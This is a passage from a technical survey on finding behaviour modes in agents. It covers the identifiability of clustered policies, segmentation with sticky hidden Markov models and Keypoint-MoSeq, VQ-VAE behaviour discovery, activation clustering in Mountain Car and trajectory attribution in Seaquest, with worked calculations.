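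How hard a problem is to solve is separate from whether it has more than one answer. The sorting example takes seconds to solve and has two answers, while a very hard graph may have only one. Finding the best K-means centres is also NP-hard, and analysts use K-means anyway. K-means can also have ties, although Hu and colleagues describe its solution as unique when they contrast it with their problem. For example, the four corners of a square split equally well into left and right or into top and bottom. Moving one point slightly breaks such a tie, whereas collecting more one-part episodes never separates A and B from C and D under the colouring rule.

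### Balls sorted by number or by position

Hu and colleagues ran into this ambiguity in an environment they later dropped, which was similar to Takeball. Four numbered balls lay at four fixed positions, in an order that changed at random. Each of the four policies fetched the ball with its own number, wherever it lay, and came back. Hu and colleagues expected four groups, one per ball number, but the neural network learned four policies that each went to a fixed position and took whatever ball was there.

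Both sets of policies generate the same distribution of trajectories. Since the order is random, a ball's position is independent of its number, so a perfect grouping by position would have an NMI of about 0 with the designers' labels. Hu and colleagues found that random starts almost always led to the grouping by position. They got the grouping by number only when they started from a grouping that already had an NMI above 0.6 with the designers' labels. If the errors are spread evenly over four equal groups, about 86 per cent of the episodes must be in the right group before the algorithm begins.

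There are many more possibilities than these two. Four balls can lie in 24 orders. If each state shows the whole layout, episodes with different layouts never share a state, so any two of them can belong to the same policy. For each layout, the four destinations can then be assigned to the four policies in any of 24 ways. Ignoring the policies' labels, this gives $24^{23}$ groupings, or about $6 \times 10^{31}$, and every one fits the recordings perfectly. The network grouped episodes by position only because going to a fixed place is easier to learn than finding a numbered ball first.

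The better grouping depends on what the explanation is for. Grouping by position gives a shorter description of the recorded trips and predicts new trips under the same conditions just as well. But it would mislead anyone who needed to trace a fault to one of the four controllers, since each group mixes the output of all four. It would also fail if conditions changed. If someone put ball 3 in a fifth place, the policy that fetches ball 3 would go there, while the position policies predict no trips there. The designers' grouping explains the agent better in this case because it describes the rule the agent follows.

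Someone with access to the agents could settle the question by moving a ball. Otherwise, longer recordings might settle it. If the balls were shuffled twice during an episode, giving three rounds, a policy that follows a ball number would go to the same position in all three rounds in only one episode in 16, and the other 15 would rule out fixed positions.

### When long trajectories settle the question

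In their work on TRAIL-IRL, the model that describes agents by rewards and temperatures, Zhu and colleagues prove that sufficiently long trajectories do determine the groups. More precisely, the probabilities of all possible trajectories of that length determine how many rewards and temperatures there are, what they are, and how common each combination is. Only the labels remain arbitrary. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

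- The analyst knows the environment, including the probability of each next state.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- One reward and one temperature govern a trajectory from start to finish, and the agent chooses actions by the model's formula.
- Rewards are combinations of known features, average zero over the actions in each state, and all have the same overall size.
- All rewards differ, all temperatures differ, and every combination of the two occurs.

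If a trajectory never ends, the proportion of visits to a state on which the agent takes a given action approaches the probability given by its policy. Each trajectory is therefore enough to identify its policy, and the share of trajectories with the same policy gives that group's size. Once the size of the rewards is fixed, one reward and one temperature can be recovered from each policy.

To get from endless trajectories to finite ones, Zhu and colleagues write each model's trajectory probabilities as products of matrices. With $K$ rewards, $H$ temperatures and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, the matrices have $KH|\mathcal{S}|$ rows. By a result from linear algebra, if two such models agree on all sequences up to the sum of their matrix sizes minus one, they agree on sequences of every length. A sufficient number of steps is therefore

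$$T \geq 2KH|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

If the analyst knows only that there are at most $R$ combinations, $R$ replaces $KH$. This case is more relevant when the number of modes is unknown.

| Data | Combinations | States | Sufficient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated grid, 2 rewards × 2 temperatures | 4 | 80 | 639 |
| Simulated grid, anything up to 4 × 4 | 16 | 80 | 2,559 |
| White storks, fitted model (4 × 3) | 12 | 7,893 | 189,431 |
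| White storks, anything up to 5 × 4 | 20 | 7,893 | 315,719 |

At one move a day, 189,431 steps would take about 519 years. The stork records run from 1 August to 31 October, so none covers more than 92 days. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the fitted stork classes are the only possible ones.

It doesn't show that they are ambiguous either, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. In the grid simulations, BIC usually found the right numbers of rewards and temperatures from 1,000 steps, well below the 2,559 in the table.

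Zhu and colleagues also work through a case with one state and three actions, where the bound requires seven steps but three are enough to tell two kinds of model apart. Consistent agents take their favourite action 98 per cent of the time, and erratic ones 40 per cent. Across the mixture, agents take the first action three times in a row 45 per cent of the time, and take the first, second and third actions in that order 1.8 per cent of the time. By their inequalities, any model with a single temperature that matches the 45 per cent figure gives the second sequence a probability of at most about 1.5 per cent.

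Modes that are provably unique can still be hard to recover from data. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the trajectory probabilities exactly. In this example, an analyst estimating them from a sample would need roughly 8,000 three-step trajectories for the gap between 1.8 and 1.5 per cent to reach two standard errors. It can also be hard to tell which group a trajectory belongs to, even when the groups themselves are known. In simulations with only ten steps per trajectory, adding more trajectories improved the estimated rewards but hardly helped to classify individual trajectories.

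The ball experiment is consistent with the theorem because it appears to break the theorem's second assumption. If the layout stays fixed during an episode, the agent can never move from a state with one layout to a state with another. No trajectory, however long, shows how the same policy acts in two layouts, so behaviour in one layout can be paired freely with behaviour in another. One-part sorting episodes are ambiguous for a similar reason. An analyst can judge whether a real dataset has this problem by checking which situations occur together in the same trajectory. Longer recordings help only if they link situations that were separate before.

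### When behaviour varies continuously

The data discussed so far came from a definite number of policies, but sometimes there may be no such number. The policy behind D4RL's medium-replay data, for instance, changed throughout training. *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (Laughter, 2026) found the same problem in human driving, using 1,219 city braking events from Argoverse 2, a public collection of self-driving car data. Laughter described each event by 19 numbers, such as peak deceleration, duration and how fast the gap to the car ahead was closing, and then tried three ways of grouping the events.

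Laughter tried HDBSCAN, an extension of DBSCAN that considers all radii instead of one and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of them. With a minimum group size of 30, HDBSCAN found no groups and labelled all 1,219 events as noise. Laughter also tried K-means and Gaussian mixtures with three to six groups. To measure stability, it ran K-means on 50 random resamples of the events and calculated how well the groupings agreed.

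| Number of groups | Silhouette (K-means) | Agreement under resampling (mean ARI) | BIC (Gaussian mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.824 | −6,651 |
| 4 | 0.285 | 0.897 | −10,983 |
| 5 | 0.227 | 0.859 | −12,319 |
| 6 | 0.218 | 0.620 | −13,375 |

Laughter chose K-means with four groups: gentle, anticipatory braking (62.8 per cent of events), reactions to a rapidly closing gap (30.6 per cent), sharp, jerky braking (4.8 per cent) and outliers (1.8 per cent). Laughter calls these groups stable modes but also takes the HDBSCAN result to mean that the data form a continuous gradient. If they do, the four groups are slices of that gradient, and their number is convenient rather than correct.

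BIC doesn't help to choose, because it kept falling up to the largest model tried, even though each extra component has 19 means, 190 variances and covariances, and a weight, which add about 1,490 points to the penalty. Laughter attributes this to overfitting. Another possible cause is that many small components fit a single lopsided cloud of events better than a few large ones do, just as a curved robot movement needs several bell curves. Nobody fitted a model with one group, so the comparison couldn't have favoured a single continuous cloud.

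The high agreement under resampling is weaker evidence than it looks. K-means boundaries depend on the overall shape of the data, which a large resample nearly reproduces, so the boundaries fall in nearly the same places whether or not there are gaps between groups.

The effect is easy to calculate for data with no groups, such as 1,219 points spread evenly along a line. K-means with four clusters cuts this line at about 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. In a resample, each cut typically moves by one or two hundredths of the line's length, so between 3 and 4 per cent of the points change cluster. The ARI is about 0.9, practically the same as for the braking events. The line's silhouette is about 0.57, twice that of the braking data, although the comparison isn't quite fair because silhouettes tend to be lower in 19 dimensions than in one.

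Low stability is more informative than high stability. The drop to 0.620 with six groups is a good reason to reject that number, but high stability shows only that K-means would give a similar answer on another sample from the same source. Laughter's success in predicting an event's group from its first second doesn't show that the groups are distinct either, because any slice of a continuum is fairly predictable from measurements related to the ones that define it.

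Clustering part of the data separately is a more telling check. Among the 999 events that began at medium speed, the new groups agreed well with the old ones (ARI 0.817), but these events make up 82 per cent of the data, so they largely determined the old groups too. Among the 198 events that began below 5 metres per second, the ARI was only 0.166. Laughter concludes that drivers brake in different ways at low speed, but the same result would also be expected if braking behaviour varied along a continuum. Of the slow events, 167 belonged to the gentle group, and K-means, set to produce three clusters, had to draw its boundaries somewhere among them.

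HDBSCAN's failure doesn't prove that the behaviour is continuous, either. Groups are hard to detect by density with 1,219 points in 19 dimensions, and Laughter reports only one setting. The jerky group might be a real exception to the gradient, because its median peak jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) is 50.5 m/s³, compared with 2.3 m/s³ for gentle braking. Or the group might reflect measurement error, because the study calculates jerk from positions recorded only ten times a second, and small errors in position become large errors in jerk.

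A fairer test would generate artificial events from a single cloud with the same spread, skew and correlations as the real ones, and analyse them the same way. If the artificial events also formed four groups with similar stability and silhouettes, the real groups would need other evidence. Laughter reports no such comparison. If the real groups fail this test, an analyst can still use them as convenient categories, but a scale, such as how hard or how abruptly the driver brakes, would describe the behaviour without invented boundaries.

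## How can the behaviour of a single policy be divided into modes?

Laughter's braking events were cut out of longer drives before clustering. Most recordings are not divided this way. A delivery robot, for example, may approach a door for 20 steps, wait for 10 and retreat for 20, all in one episode. If its velocity commands are +1, 0 and −1, its average action over the episode is zero, the same as for a robot that stood still for all 50 steps. Grouping episodes by source policy doesn't separate these behaviours either, because one policy produced every episode and they all correctly fall into a single group.

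To separate approaching, waiting and retreating, an analyst has to find where each segment starts and ends, and which mode it belongs to. These tasks depend on each other, because it is hard to tell where waiting starts without knowing what it looks like, and the analyst has no examples of waiting to learn from until the boundaries are known.

Cutting every episode into windows of equal length avoids the problem but can create false modes. With windows of 20 steps, the robot's second window contains ten steps of waiting and ten of retreating, so its average velocity is −0.5. A clustering method could label this window "slow retreat", which the robot never did. Trying every set of cuts is infeasible because 50 steps have 49 possible boundaries, which give $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion, segmentations.

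One solution is to alternate between segmentation and clustering, much as K-means alternates between centres and assignments. The *Temporally aligned segmentation and clustering (TASC) framework*, designed for recordings of movement in experiments and clinics, compares candidate segments with the current cluster centres after aligning them in time. It then selects the best segments that don't overlap, clusters them again and repeats. As in K-means, a poor start may lead to a poor result, because inaccurate centres can make the method cut the recording in the wrong places.

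Outside information, such as weak task labels, can make the first cuts more reliable. LOKI, the method in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026), uses these labels to divide long recordings into coarse segments. A second model then refines the segments without labels, and repeated clustering determines the final boundaries.

### Hidden Markov models and persistence

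A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) finds boundaries and modes within a single probability model. It assumes that the agent is in one unobserved mode at each step, that each mode produces its own typical data, and that the next mode depends only on the current one. If $z_t$ is the mode at step $t$ and $x_t$ the recorded data, the joint probability is

$$P(x, z) = P(z_1)\,P(x_1 \mid z_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} P(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\,P(x_t \mid z_t).$$

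A boundary is any step at which $z_t$ changes. Given the model's probabilities, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of modes without listing every possible sequence. For three modes and 50 steps, it compares only 49 × 9 = 441 transitions.

The transition probabilities keep the model from switching modes at every noisy reading. Suppose the robot's measured velocity varies around +1, 0 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one reading during the wait is 0.6. Taken alone, this reading favours "approach" over "wait" by about 1.5 to 1. But labelling it "approach" requires a switch into that mode and another back. If the robot stays in its mode with a probability of 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the others with a probability of 0.05, two stays are $(0.9/0.05)^2 = 324$ times as likely as two switches, so the model treats the reading as noise.

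A real but brief approach during the wait can disappear in the same way. If each reading during it is exactly +1, it favours "approach" by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so several readings in a row are needed to outweigh the two switches:

| Probability of staying in a mode | Average stay (steps) | Shortest brief approach detected (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (no persistence) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
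| 0.99 | 100 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 8 |

An ordinary HMM needs the number of modes in advance. The *hierarchical Dirichlet process* HMM removes this requirement by extending the Dirichlet process mixture to sequences. It starts with an unlimited list of modes whose overall popularities, $\beta_1, \beta_2, \ldots$, add up to 1. Each mode's transition probabilities are a random variation on these popularities. Because all modes share the list, a robot can enter the same "wait" mode from either "approach" or "retreat". If each mode had its own list, it would lead to new modes that no other mode could lead to.

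This model has a weakness, which Fox, Sudderth and colleagues addressed in 2008 with a "sticky" version. The basic model has no built-in preference for staying in a mode. It can therefore describe one long wait as rapid alternation between two nearly identical "wait" modes, which makes the count too high. The sticky version adds a persistence parameter, $\kappa$, to the probability of staying. For mode $j$, the expected probability before seeing any data is

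$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_{jj}] = \frac{\alpha\beta_j + \kappa}{\alpha + \kappa},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how closely each mode's transitions follow the shared list. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta_j = 0.25$, the expected probability is 0.25 if $\kappa$ is 0, and 0.925 if $\kappa$ is 36. A mode with a staying probability of 0.925 lasts 13 steps on average.

The data can override this expectation, so the effect of a given $\kappa$ depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose that in a provisional segmentation, 10,000 transitions start in a mode and 8,000 of them stay in it. With $\kappa = 100$, the estimated staying probability is 8,100/10,100, or 0.80, almost the same as the estimate from the counts alone. With $\kappa = 100{,}000$, it is 108,000/110,000, or 0.98, and the average stay rises from 5 steps to 55. An analyst therefore can't simply reuse a $\kappa$ chosen for a smaller dataset.

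The choice of $x_t$ matters as much as persistence. The sorting robot moves red parts right and blue parts left. An HMM fitted to its actions alone would find two modes, moving right and moving left, which switch whenever the colour changes. If each mode is instead a small policy, with $P(a_t \mid s_t, z_t)$ in place of $P(x_t \mid z_t)$, a single mode, the sorting rule, explains everything the robot does. An analyst looking for changes of strategy needs modes that are policies, because switches between movement modes mostly reflect the order in which the parts arrived.

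### Finding the "syllables" of mouse behaviour

Neuroscientists have used sticky models of this kind extensively to study animal behaviour. Keypoint-MoSeq (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) starts from video in which a tracking program has located points on the animal's body, such as the nose, ears and base of the tail. It then divides the animal's movement into short recurring units called syllables, such as a turn, a pause or a rise onto the hind legs.

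Each syllable is a rule for how the pose changes, so a single syllable can contain many poses. In simplified form, with $y_t$ as the pose,

$$y_t = A_z\,y_{t-1} + b_z + \text{noise},$$

where the matrix $A_z$ and the vector $b_z$ belong to syllable $z$. The full model uses several earlier poses. A new syllable begins when a different rule predicts the next movements better.

Because of tracking errors, a tracked point may jump back and forth by a few pixels while the mouse sits still, and a simpler model can label these jumps as rapid changes of behaviour. Keypoint-MoSeq therefore estimates the true pose and the tracking noise separately. Raising $\kappa$ alone would also suppress the false switches, but it would remove some brief real movements.

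The analyst sets the time scale by adjusting $\kappa$ until the syllables have a suitable typical length. For mice, Weinreb and colleagues aimed for a median of about 400 milliseconds, or 12 frames of video at 30 frames a second. Earlier work on mice had suggested this scale, and abrupt changes in the animals' movement occur at a similar rate. Because the analyst chooses the median syllable length, it is not evidence that mouse behaviour comes in units of 400 milliseconds.

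The positions of the boundaries provide better evidence, because the model receives a target for typical syllable length but no information about where a particular syllable should end. Weinreb and colleagues found that its boundaries matched abrupt changes in pose better than those of commonly used alternatives. Its syllables also corresponded better to neural activity and to human descriptions of the behaviour. The comparison with neural activity is especially useful because the model never received those data.

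The same software can find faster units. Weinreb and colleagues used it to identify rapid movements aligned with sniffing in mice, and it also found a range of rhythmic behaviours in fruit flies. Both results show that the number of modes depends on the time scale. Walking may be one mode at a coarse scale, while each phase of the stride may be a separate mode at a fine scale. An analyst of a simulated walker would also have to choose a time scale. Fitting the model with several values of $\kappa$ would at least show which boundaries persist across scales and which appear at only one.

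### Turning behaviour into a graph of codes

A neural network can learn to summarise the data before it is grouped. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) does this for recordings without rewards. The method turns sequences into codes, groups the codes into behaviours, and then links individual actions to those behaviours.

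The first stage uses a *vector-quantised variational autoencoder* (VQ-VAE). This is an autoencoder that has to take its summary of each step from a fixed list of vectors, the *codebook*. If the encoder outputs $h_t$ for step $t$ and the codebook contains $e_1, \ldots, e_M$, the step receives the code

$$c_t = \arg\min_m \lVert h_t - e_m \rVert.$$

The encoder is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It can take account of other steps in the sequence, so two identical actions can receive different codes in different contexts. The sequences were up to 50 steps long for two of the tasks and 60 for the third.

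Codes are usually too fine to count as behaviours, so the second stage groups them. It builds a graph that links codes more strongly if they lie close together in the codebook or often follow one another in the recordings. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between closeness and transitions. Grouping by closeness alone could separate the two halves of a running stride because they involve different movements, but the frequent transitions between them help keep them together.

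*Spectral clustering* then cuts the graph where the links are weak. It uses the matrix $L = D - S$, where $S$ contains the link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each code's total link strength. The number of eigenvalues of $L$ near zero is a common guide to the number of groups. For example, suppose four codes are in a row, with links of strength 1 between the first and second and between the third and fourth, but only 0.1 between the second and third. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Two are close to zero and the others are much larger, which indicates two groups.

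Each step belongs to the same group as its code, so a new segment begins wherever the group changes. The method has no persistence parameter like $\kappa$. The transition frequencies reduce needless switching, but a single unusual code can still create a one-step segment.

### How many behaviours did the codes reveal?

Rishav and colleagues first tested the method on recordings from partly trained agents in three environments. These were HalfCheetah (the simulated two-legged runner), *Seaquest* (an Atari game in which a submarine shoots enemies and has to surface for oxygen), and the team's own grid world, which had lava and two goals.

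| Environment | Codes available | $\lambda$ | Groups | Examples of the names given to groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.7 | 10 | Running on hind legs; falling with recovery |
| Seaquest | 128 | 0.6 | 10 | Filling oxygen; moving left |
| Grid with lava | 16 | 0.4 | 12 | Crossing lava; stuck at obstacle or wall |

The analyst doesn't set the number of groups directly, but it changes with $\lambda$. In the grid world, the team chose the value that gave the most groups and the most distinct ones. They also say that they tuned $\lambda$ to get groups that people could interpret, and that other values might also give groups that reflect some kind of behaviour. The team therefore got ten or twelve groups at a setting they found useful, and a different aim could have led to a different number.

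Judging by the groups' names, the method seems to produce somewhat too many groups. In *Seaquest*, three of the ten groups are called "exploration variety", and in the grid world two are called "transition stage". The method may have found differences that the team's names don't capture, or it may have split one behaviour into several groups. One HalfCheetah group also consists of the initial states of sequences, and one *Seaquest* group consists of moments when the agent is killed, so these are not really ways of acting.

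The size of the codebook had less effect on the reconstruction. In the grid world, codebooks of 16, 32, 64 and 128 vectors reconstructed the data almost equally well, but larger ones left more vectors unused, so the team chose 16. This choice is sensible, but it sets only an upper limit on the number of behaviours, because there can't be more groups than vectors.

### Attributing an action to a behaviour

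For the third stage, Rishav and colleagues train one policy on the whole dataset, and a separate behaviour-cloning model on the segments in each group. To explain an action by the main policy, they find the group whose model would have acted most similarly in the same state. For continuous actions with $d$ components, the chosen group is

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \frac{\lVert a - \hat{a}_k \rVert^2}{d},$$

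where $a$ is the policy's action and $\hat{a}_k$ is the prediction of group $k$'s model. For discrete actions, such as the buttons in *Seaquest*, they compare probabilities using cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Suppose the runner's policy chooses the action (0.6, −0.2). The "running" model predicts (0.5, −0.1) and the "leaping" model predicts (0.9, 0.3). The mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.17, so the method attributes the action to running.

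Policy-Guided K-means also assigns behaviour to the cloned policy that predicts it best, but it adds up the evidence from a whole trajectory, while the rule here uses only one action. Running and leaping may require almost the same push at some moments, and then a small prediction error can change which group the action is assigned to. The rule also assigns every action to a group, even if none of the models predicts it well. Reporting the size of the error and the margin over the second-best group would reveal both problems.

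Rishav and colleagues evaluated their method in four environments. They report that it beat trajectory-level baselines on both fidelity and cluster coherence, and that people preferred its explanations. Those baselines explain an action by reference to whole episodes. In this field, fidelity usually means how closely an explanation matches what the policy does, and coherence means how similar the members of a cluster are.

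Segments should be somewhat more coherent than whole episodes simply because they are shorter. In the delivery robot's episode, velocities range from −1 to +1, and their variance over the 50 steps is 0.8. Cutting the episode at the two correct boundaries reduces the variance within each segment to zero. But even a single cut in the middle reduces the average variance to 0.16, because one half is then mostly approach and the other mostly retreat. A comparison with segments of the same lengths but random boundaries would show how much of the advantage comes from finding the correct boundaries.

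Better fidelity means the behaviour models match the policy's actions more closely, but it doesn't show that the policy learned an action from the segments in the chosen group. To test that, a researcher could remove those segments, retrain the policy and see whether the action changes. It may not change if the policy can learn the same action from other segments.

### Clustering the activations of a trained network

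All these methods use data that an observer could record. An analyst with access to the trained network can also examine how it represents each situation. Remman and Lekkas did this for their Mountain Car policy, which either climbs directly or takes a run-up first.

They changed the game's reward to −1 for each step before the car reaches the goal and 100 for reaching it, so that faster runs always score higher. After training, they ran the policy from 100 starting states, spread evenly over the possible positions and velocities. At every step, they recorded the outputs of the 64 units in the network's second-to-last layer, so each episode became a path through a 64-dimensional space.

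Many of those dimensions were redundant, since some units were constant and others were strongly correlated. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, showed that 13 directions accounted for about 99.9 per cent of the variance. Remman and Lekkas therefore reduced the data to 13 dimensions, using a different method, Pairwise Controlled Manifold Approximation Projection (PaCMAP).

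PaCMAP arranges points in fewer dimensions by pulling some pairs together and pushing others apart. If $\tilde{d}_{ij}$ is the squared distance between two points in the new space, it minimises

$$w_1 \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \frac{\tilde{d}_{ij}}{10 + \tilde{d}_{ij}} + w_2 \sum_{\text{mid-near pairs}} \frac{\tilde{d}_{ij}}{10{,}000 + \tilde{d}_{ij}} + w_3 \sum_{\text{further pairs}} \frac{1}{1 + \tilde{d}_{ij}}.$$

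The first two sums grow as their pairs move apart, and the third grows as its pairs move together. The neighbours preserve local detail, while the mid-near pairs help preserve the overall layout. The original distances affect only the choice of pairs, so two neighbours that were far apart can end up as close together as two that were almost identical.

The next step was to cut and group the paths with TRACLUS, a method originally applied to the tracks of hurricanes and animals. It cuts each path wherever the path changes quickly and replaces each stretch between cuts with a straight line. It then groups the lines from all episodes together, using a version of DBSCAN. The distance between two lines combines how far apart they lie sideways, how far one is shifted along the other, and how much their directions differ.

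### The settings behind 17 or 42 clusters

TRACLUS doesn't ask for the number of clusters but, like DBSCAN, needs a radius $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of neighbours, called MinLns. A larger radius tends to join groups, and a higher minimum leaves more lines as noise. Remman and Lekkas chose both automatically. For each radius, they counted the neighbours of every line, divided each count by the total to get a share $p_i$, and calculated the entropy,

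$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

They kept the radius with the lowest entropy. If the radius is tiny, every line has only itself as a neighbour, and if it is huge, every line has all the others. In both cases every line has an equal share of the total neighbour count, so the entropy is at its maximum. A useful radius gives lines in dense areas many neighbours and isolated lines few. Suppose three of four lines lie close together and the fourth is far away. At a suitable radius the neighbour counts, including each line itself, are 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the entropy is 1.90 bits instead of the maximum 2. MinLns is the average count rounded up, which is 3 in this example.

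These rules left many lines as noise, so the team assigned each noise line to the cluster with the nearest lines and repeated this until the clusters stopped changing. Every moment of every episode then belongs to a cluster, but unusual behaviour can no longer stand out as noise.

For the same policy and episodes, the procedure found 17 clusters without PaCMAP and 42 with it. Remman and Lekkas prefer the 42 because several of the 17 contained mixed behaviour. One of them included moments when the car was moving right and accelerating right, moving right and accelerating left, and moving left and accelerating left.

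PaCMAP may help because it evens out the density of the data, and methods like DBSCAN have trouble with uneven density. But pushing distant pairs apart can also create gaps that were not in the activations. To choose the number of neighbours for PaCMAP, the team made two-dimensional maps with many values and picked the one that separated the data most clearly while keeping the trajectories structured. This choice favours well-separated clusters. The difference between 17 and 42 suggests that either number depends on the whole procedure, not just the policy.

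### What the Mountain Car clusters revealed

Remman and Lekkas looked most closely at the boundary between the car having enough mechanical energy to reach the goal directly and having too little. A small mistake there can force the car to go back for another run-up. They interpreted two clusters near this boundary from what the car did in them.

In one cluster, the car accelerates right, apparently to climb directly to the goal. In an episode that starts at position −0.35 with a velocity of 0.028, however, the policy soon turns the car back to the left. Under the game's standard equations, a car with this start cannot reach the goal directly. Even at full acceleration to the right, it stalls at a position of about 0.27, short of the point at about 0.31 where the slope becomes gentle enough for the engine to overcome gravity.

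The other cluster shows a transition behaviour, in which the car switches the direction of its acceleration. One of its episodes starts at rest at −0.7 and goes straight to the goal after the switch, while another first goes up the left-hand hill. By the same equations, full acceleration to the right is enough to reach the goal from −0.7, so the initial switch only wastes time.

The team tested both interpretations by overriding the policy's first actions:

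| Start (position, velocity) | Change | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35, 0.028 | Accelerate left for one step | 17 | 22 |
| −0.7, 0 | Accelerate right for three steps | 37 | 41 |

Each point of reward is one time step, so the first change saved five steps out of about 83 and the second saved four out of about 63, roughly 6 per cent each. The policy's opening actions were therefore not the best available from those two states. The team chose both examples by hand, so they don't show how much a similar change would help on average. Neither state is a normal start, because in the standard game the car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4.

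The improvements also required knowledge of the game, because the clustering did not identify which behaviours were poor. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that domain knowledge alone could have revealed these mistakes in such a simple environment. Clusters of activations would be more useful for a robot with dozens of joints, whose full state space cannot be inspected on one plot, but Remman and Lekkas left such tests to future work.

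### Visible actions and internal activations

Clustering visible behaviour requires only recordings, so an analyst can use it on people, animals and agents whose networks are unavailable. However, it can't distinguish when an agent does the same thing for different reasons. A robot may send identical commands when it waits because a door is closed and when it waits because its battery is low. Including the state in the clustering helps only if the recordings contain the relevant facts.

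The activations may differ between those two waits, but a difference in activations doesn't always affect behaviour. The Mountain Car policy's final layer computes one average action by taking a weighted sum of 64 numbers and limiting its size. Changes to the 64 numbers that leave the weighted sum the same don't affect the action.

In a network with two units, the action might depend only on the first, with positive values meaning "right" and negative values "left". The activations (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 3) would then produce the same action despite being a distance of 3 apart, while (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) would produce opposite actions despite being only 0.2 apart. A clustering method based on distance will tend to separate the first pair and join the second, which may be why some of the 17 clusters mixed acceleration to the left and right.

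The Mountain Car network also has no memory. Its activations depend only on the current position and velocity, so a cluster of activations corresponds to a set of regions in the position-velocity plane, grouped according to how the network transforms those inputs. Such a cluster can't reveal a plan that the agent carries from one step to the next. In a network with memory, activations could contain information that the current state doesn't, so clustering them would have a clearer advantage.

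Neither kind of cluster shows what causes the behaviour. Overriding the car's first action tests how the action affects the reward, not how the activations affect the choice of action. A researcher could test the activations' effect by replacing some of them in one situation with those from another cluster and checking whether the action changes. If it doesn't, the difference between the original and replacement activations has no effect on that choice.

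Changing the environment can test an agent's aim. In the platform game *CoinRun*, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and kept heading for the end of the level. An observer who saw only the original levels could easily have described the behaviour as a "go to the coin" mode. Recordings from those levels could not have been used to tell the two aims apart, because the coin and the end were always in the same place, and activations recorded there would have had the same limitation.

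## Do the discovered modes help people understand an agent?

The name "go to the coin" would have made sense to anyone who watched only the original *CoinRun* levels, and it would have predicted what the agent did there. But it would have been wrong about what guided the agent. A researcher can make three separate claims about a cluster, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| People can recognise what the cluster means | People who didn't choose its name sort new segments into members and non-members |
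| Knowing the modes helps to predict the agent | People who know the modes forecast its actions in new situations, and others forecast without them |
| The cluster identifies what caused a decision | A researcher changes the supposed cause, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the decision changes |

In the prediction test, the comparison group should watch the same recordings without the cluster labels, because watching an agent for longer could itself improve forecasts. If the labels raised the share of correct forecasts from 60 to 70 per cent, the test would need about 350 independent forecasts per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

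### Retraining without a cluster

One possible cause of a decision is the data from which the agent learned. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, propose a method called trajectory attribution, which looks for the group of training trajectories behind each decision. It works in five steps:

1. A neural network turns each trajectory into a series of vectors, and the method averages them into one.
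2. X-means clusters the averages. This extension of K-means splits a cluster in two when a statistical score such as BIC favours the split, so it chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. The method adds up all the trajectory vectors and rescales the total to get one vector, $\bar{d}$, that summarises the dataset. It computes a similar vector, $\bar{d}_j$, for the dataset without cluster $j$.
4. It trains one policy, $\pi$, on all the data, and another, $\pi_j$, on the data without cluster $j$. The algorithm, settings and starting weights are the same each time.
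5. For the decision in question, it finds the policies whose actions differ most from the original one. If several tie, it picks the cluster whose removal changed the dataset's summary least.

For state $s$, the last step is

$$\mathcal{K} = \arg\max_j \, \mathrm{dist}\big(\pi(s), \pi_j(s)\big), \qquad c^* = \arg\min_{j \in \mathcal{K}} W(\bar{d}, \bar{d}_j),$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other.

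Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction, and its training data has three clusters, A, B and C. The robot still turns left when retrained without A, but turns right when retrained without B or without C. Removing B changes the data summary by 0.1 and removing C changes it by 0.4, so the method attributes the left turn to B. It picks the cluster with the smaller change because it aims to find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence would change the decision.

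When Deshmukh and colleagues tried the method, X-means found 10 clusters in a small grid world with lava, 8 in *Seaquest* and 10 in HalfCheetah. They cut the *Seaquest* recordings into 30-step pieces and the HalfCheetah recordings into 25-step pieces, partly because those lengths gave better clusters. In one grid-world example, the agent moves right from a certain square, and the method attributes this to three trajectories. Some of them never come near that square, so an analyst who looked only for recordings of similar situations would have missed those trajectories.

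Removing one cluster at a time can miss a cause when the agent can learn the same action from another cluster. As printed, the rule also returns a cluster when no removal changes the action, because all the distances are then equal to zero.

### The missing control in *Seaquest*

In the grid world, removing a cluster changed the agent's action in 2 to 14 per cent of states. The *Seaquest* results, shown in the table, are very different. The table lists the clusters by how much removing each one changed the data summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value column gives the retrained agent's estimated long-term return from the start of the game, which was 86.0 for the agent trained on all the data.

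| Cluster removed | Change in data summary | Actions changed | Estimated value | Share of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 92.5% | 87.3 | 31.5% |
| 7 | 0.31 | 92.5% | 89.2 | 25.8% |
| 0 | 0.48 | 92.5% | 50.9 | 11.3% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 89.9% | 58.2 | 9.7% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 92.4% | 70.9 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 94.0% | 3.0 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 89.8% | 57.6 | 4.8% |
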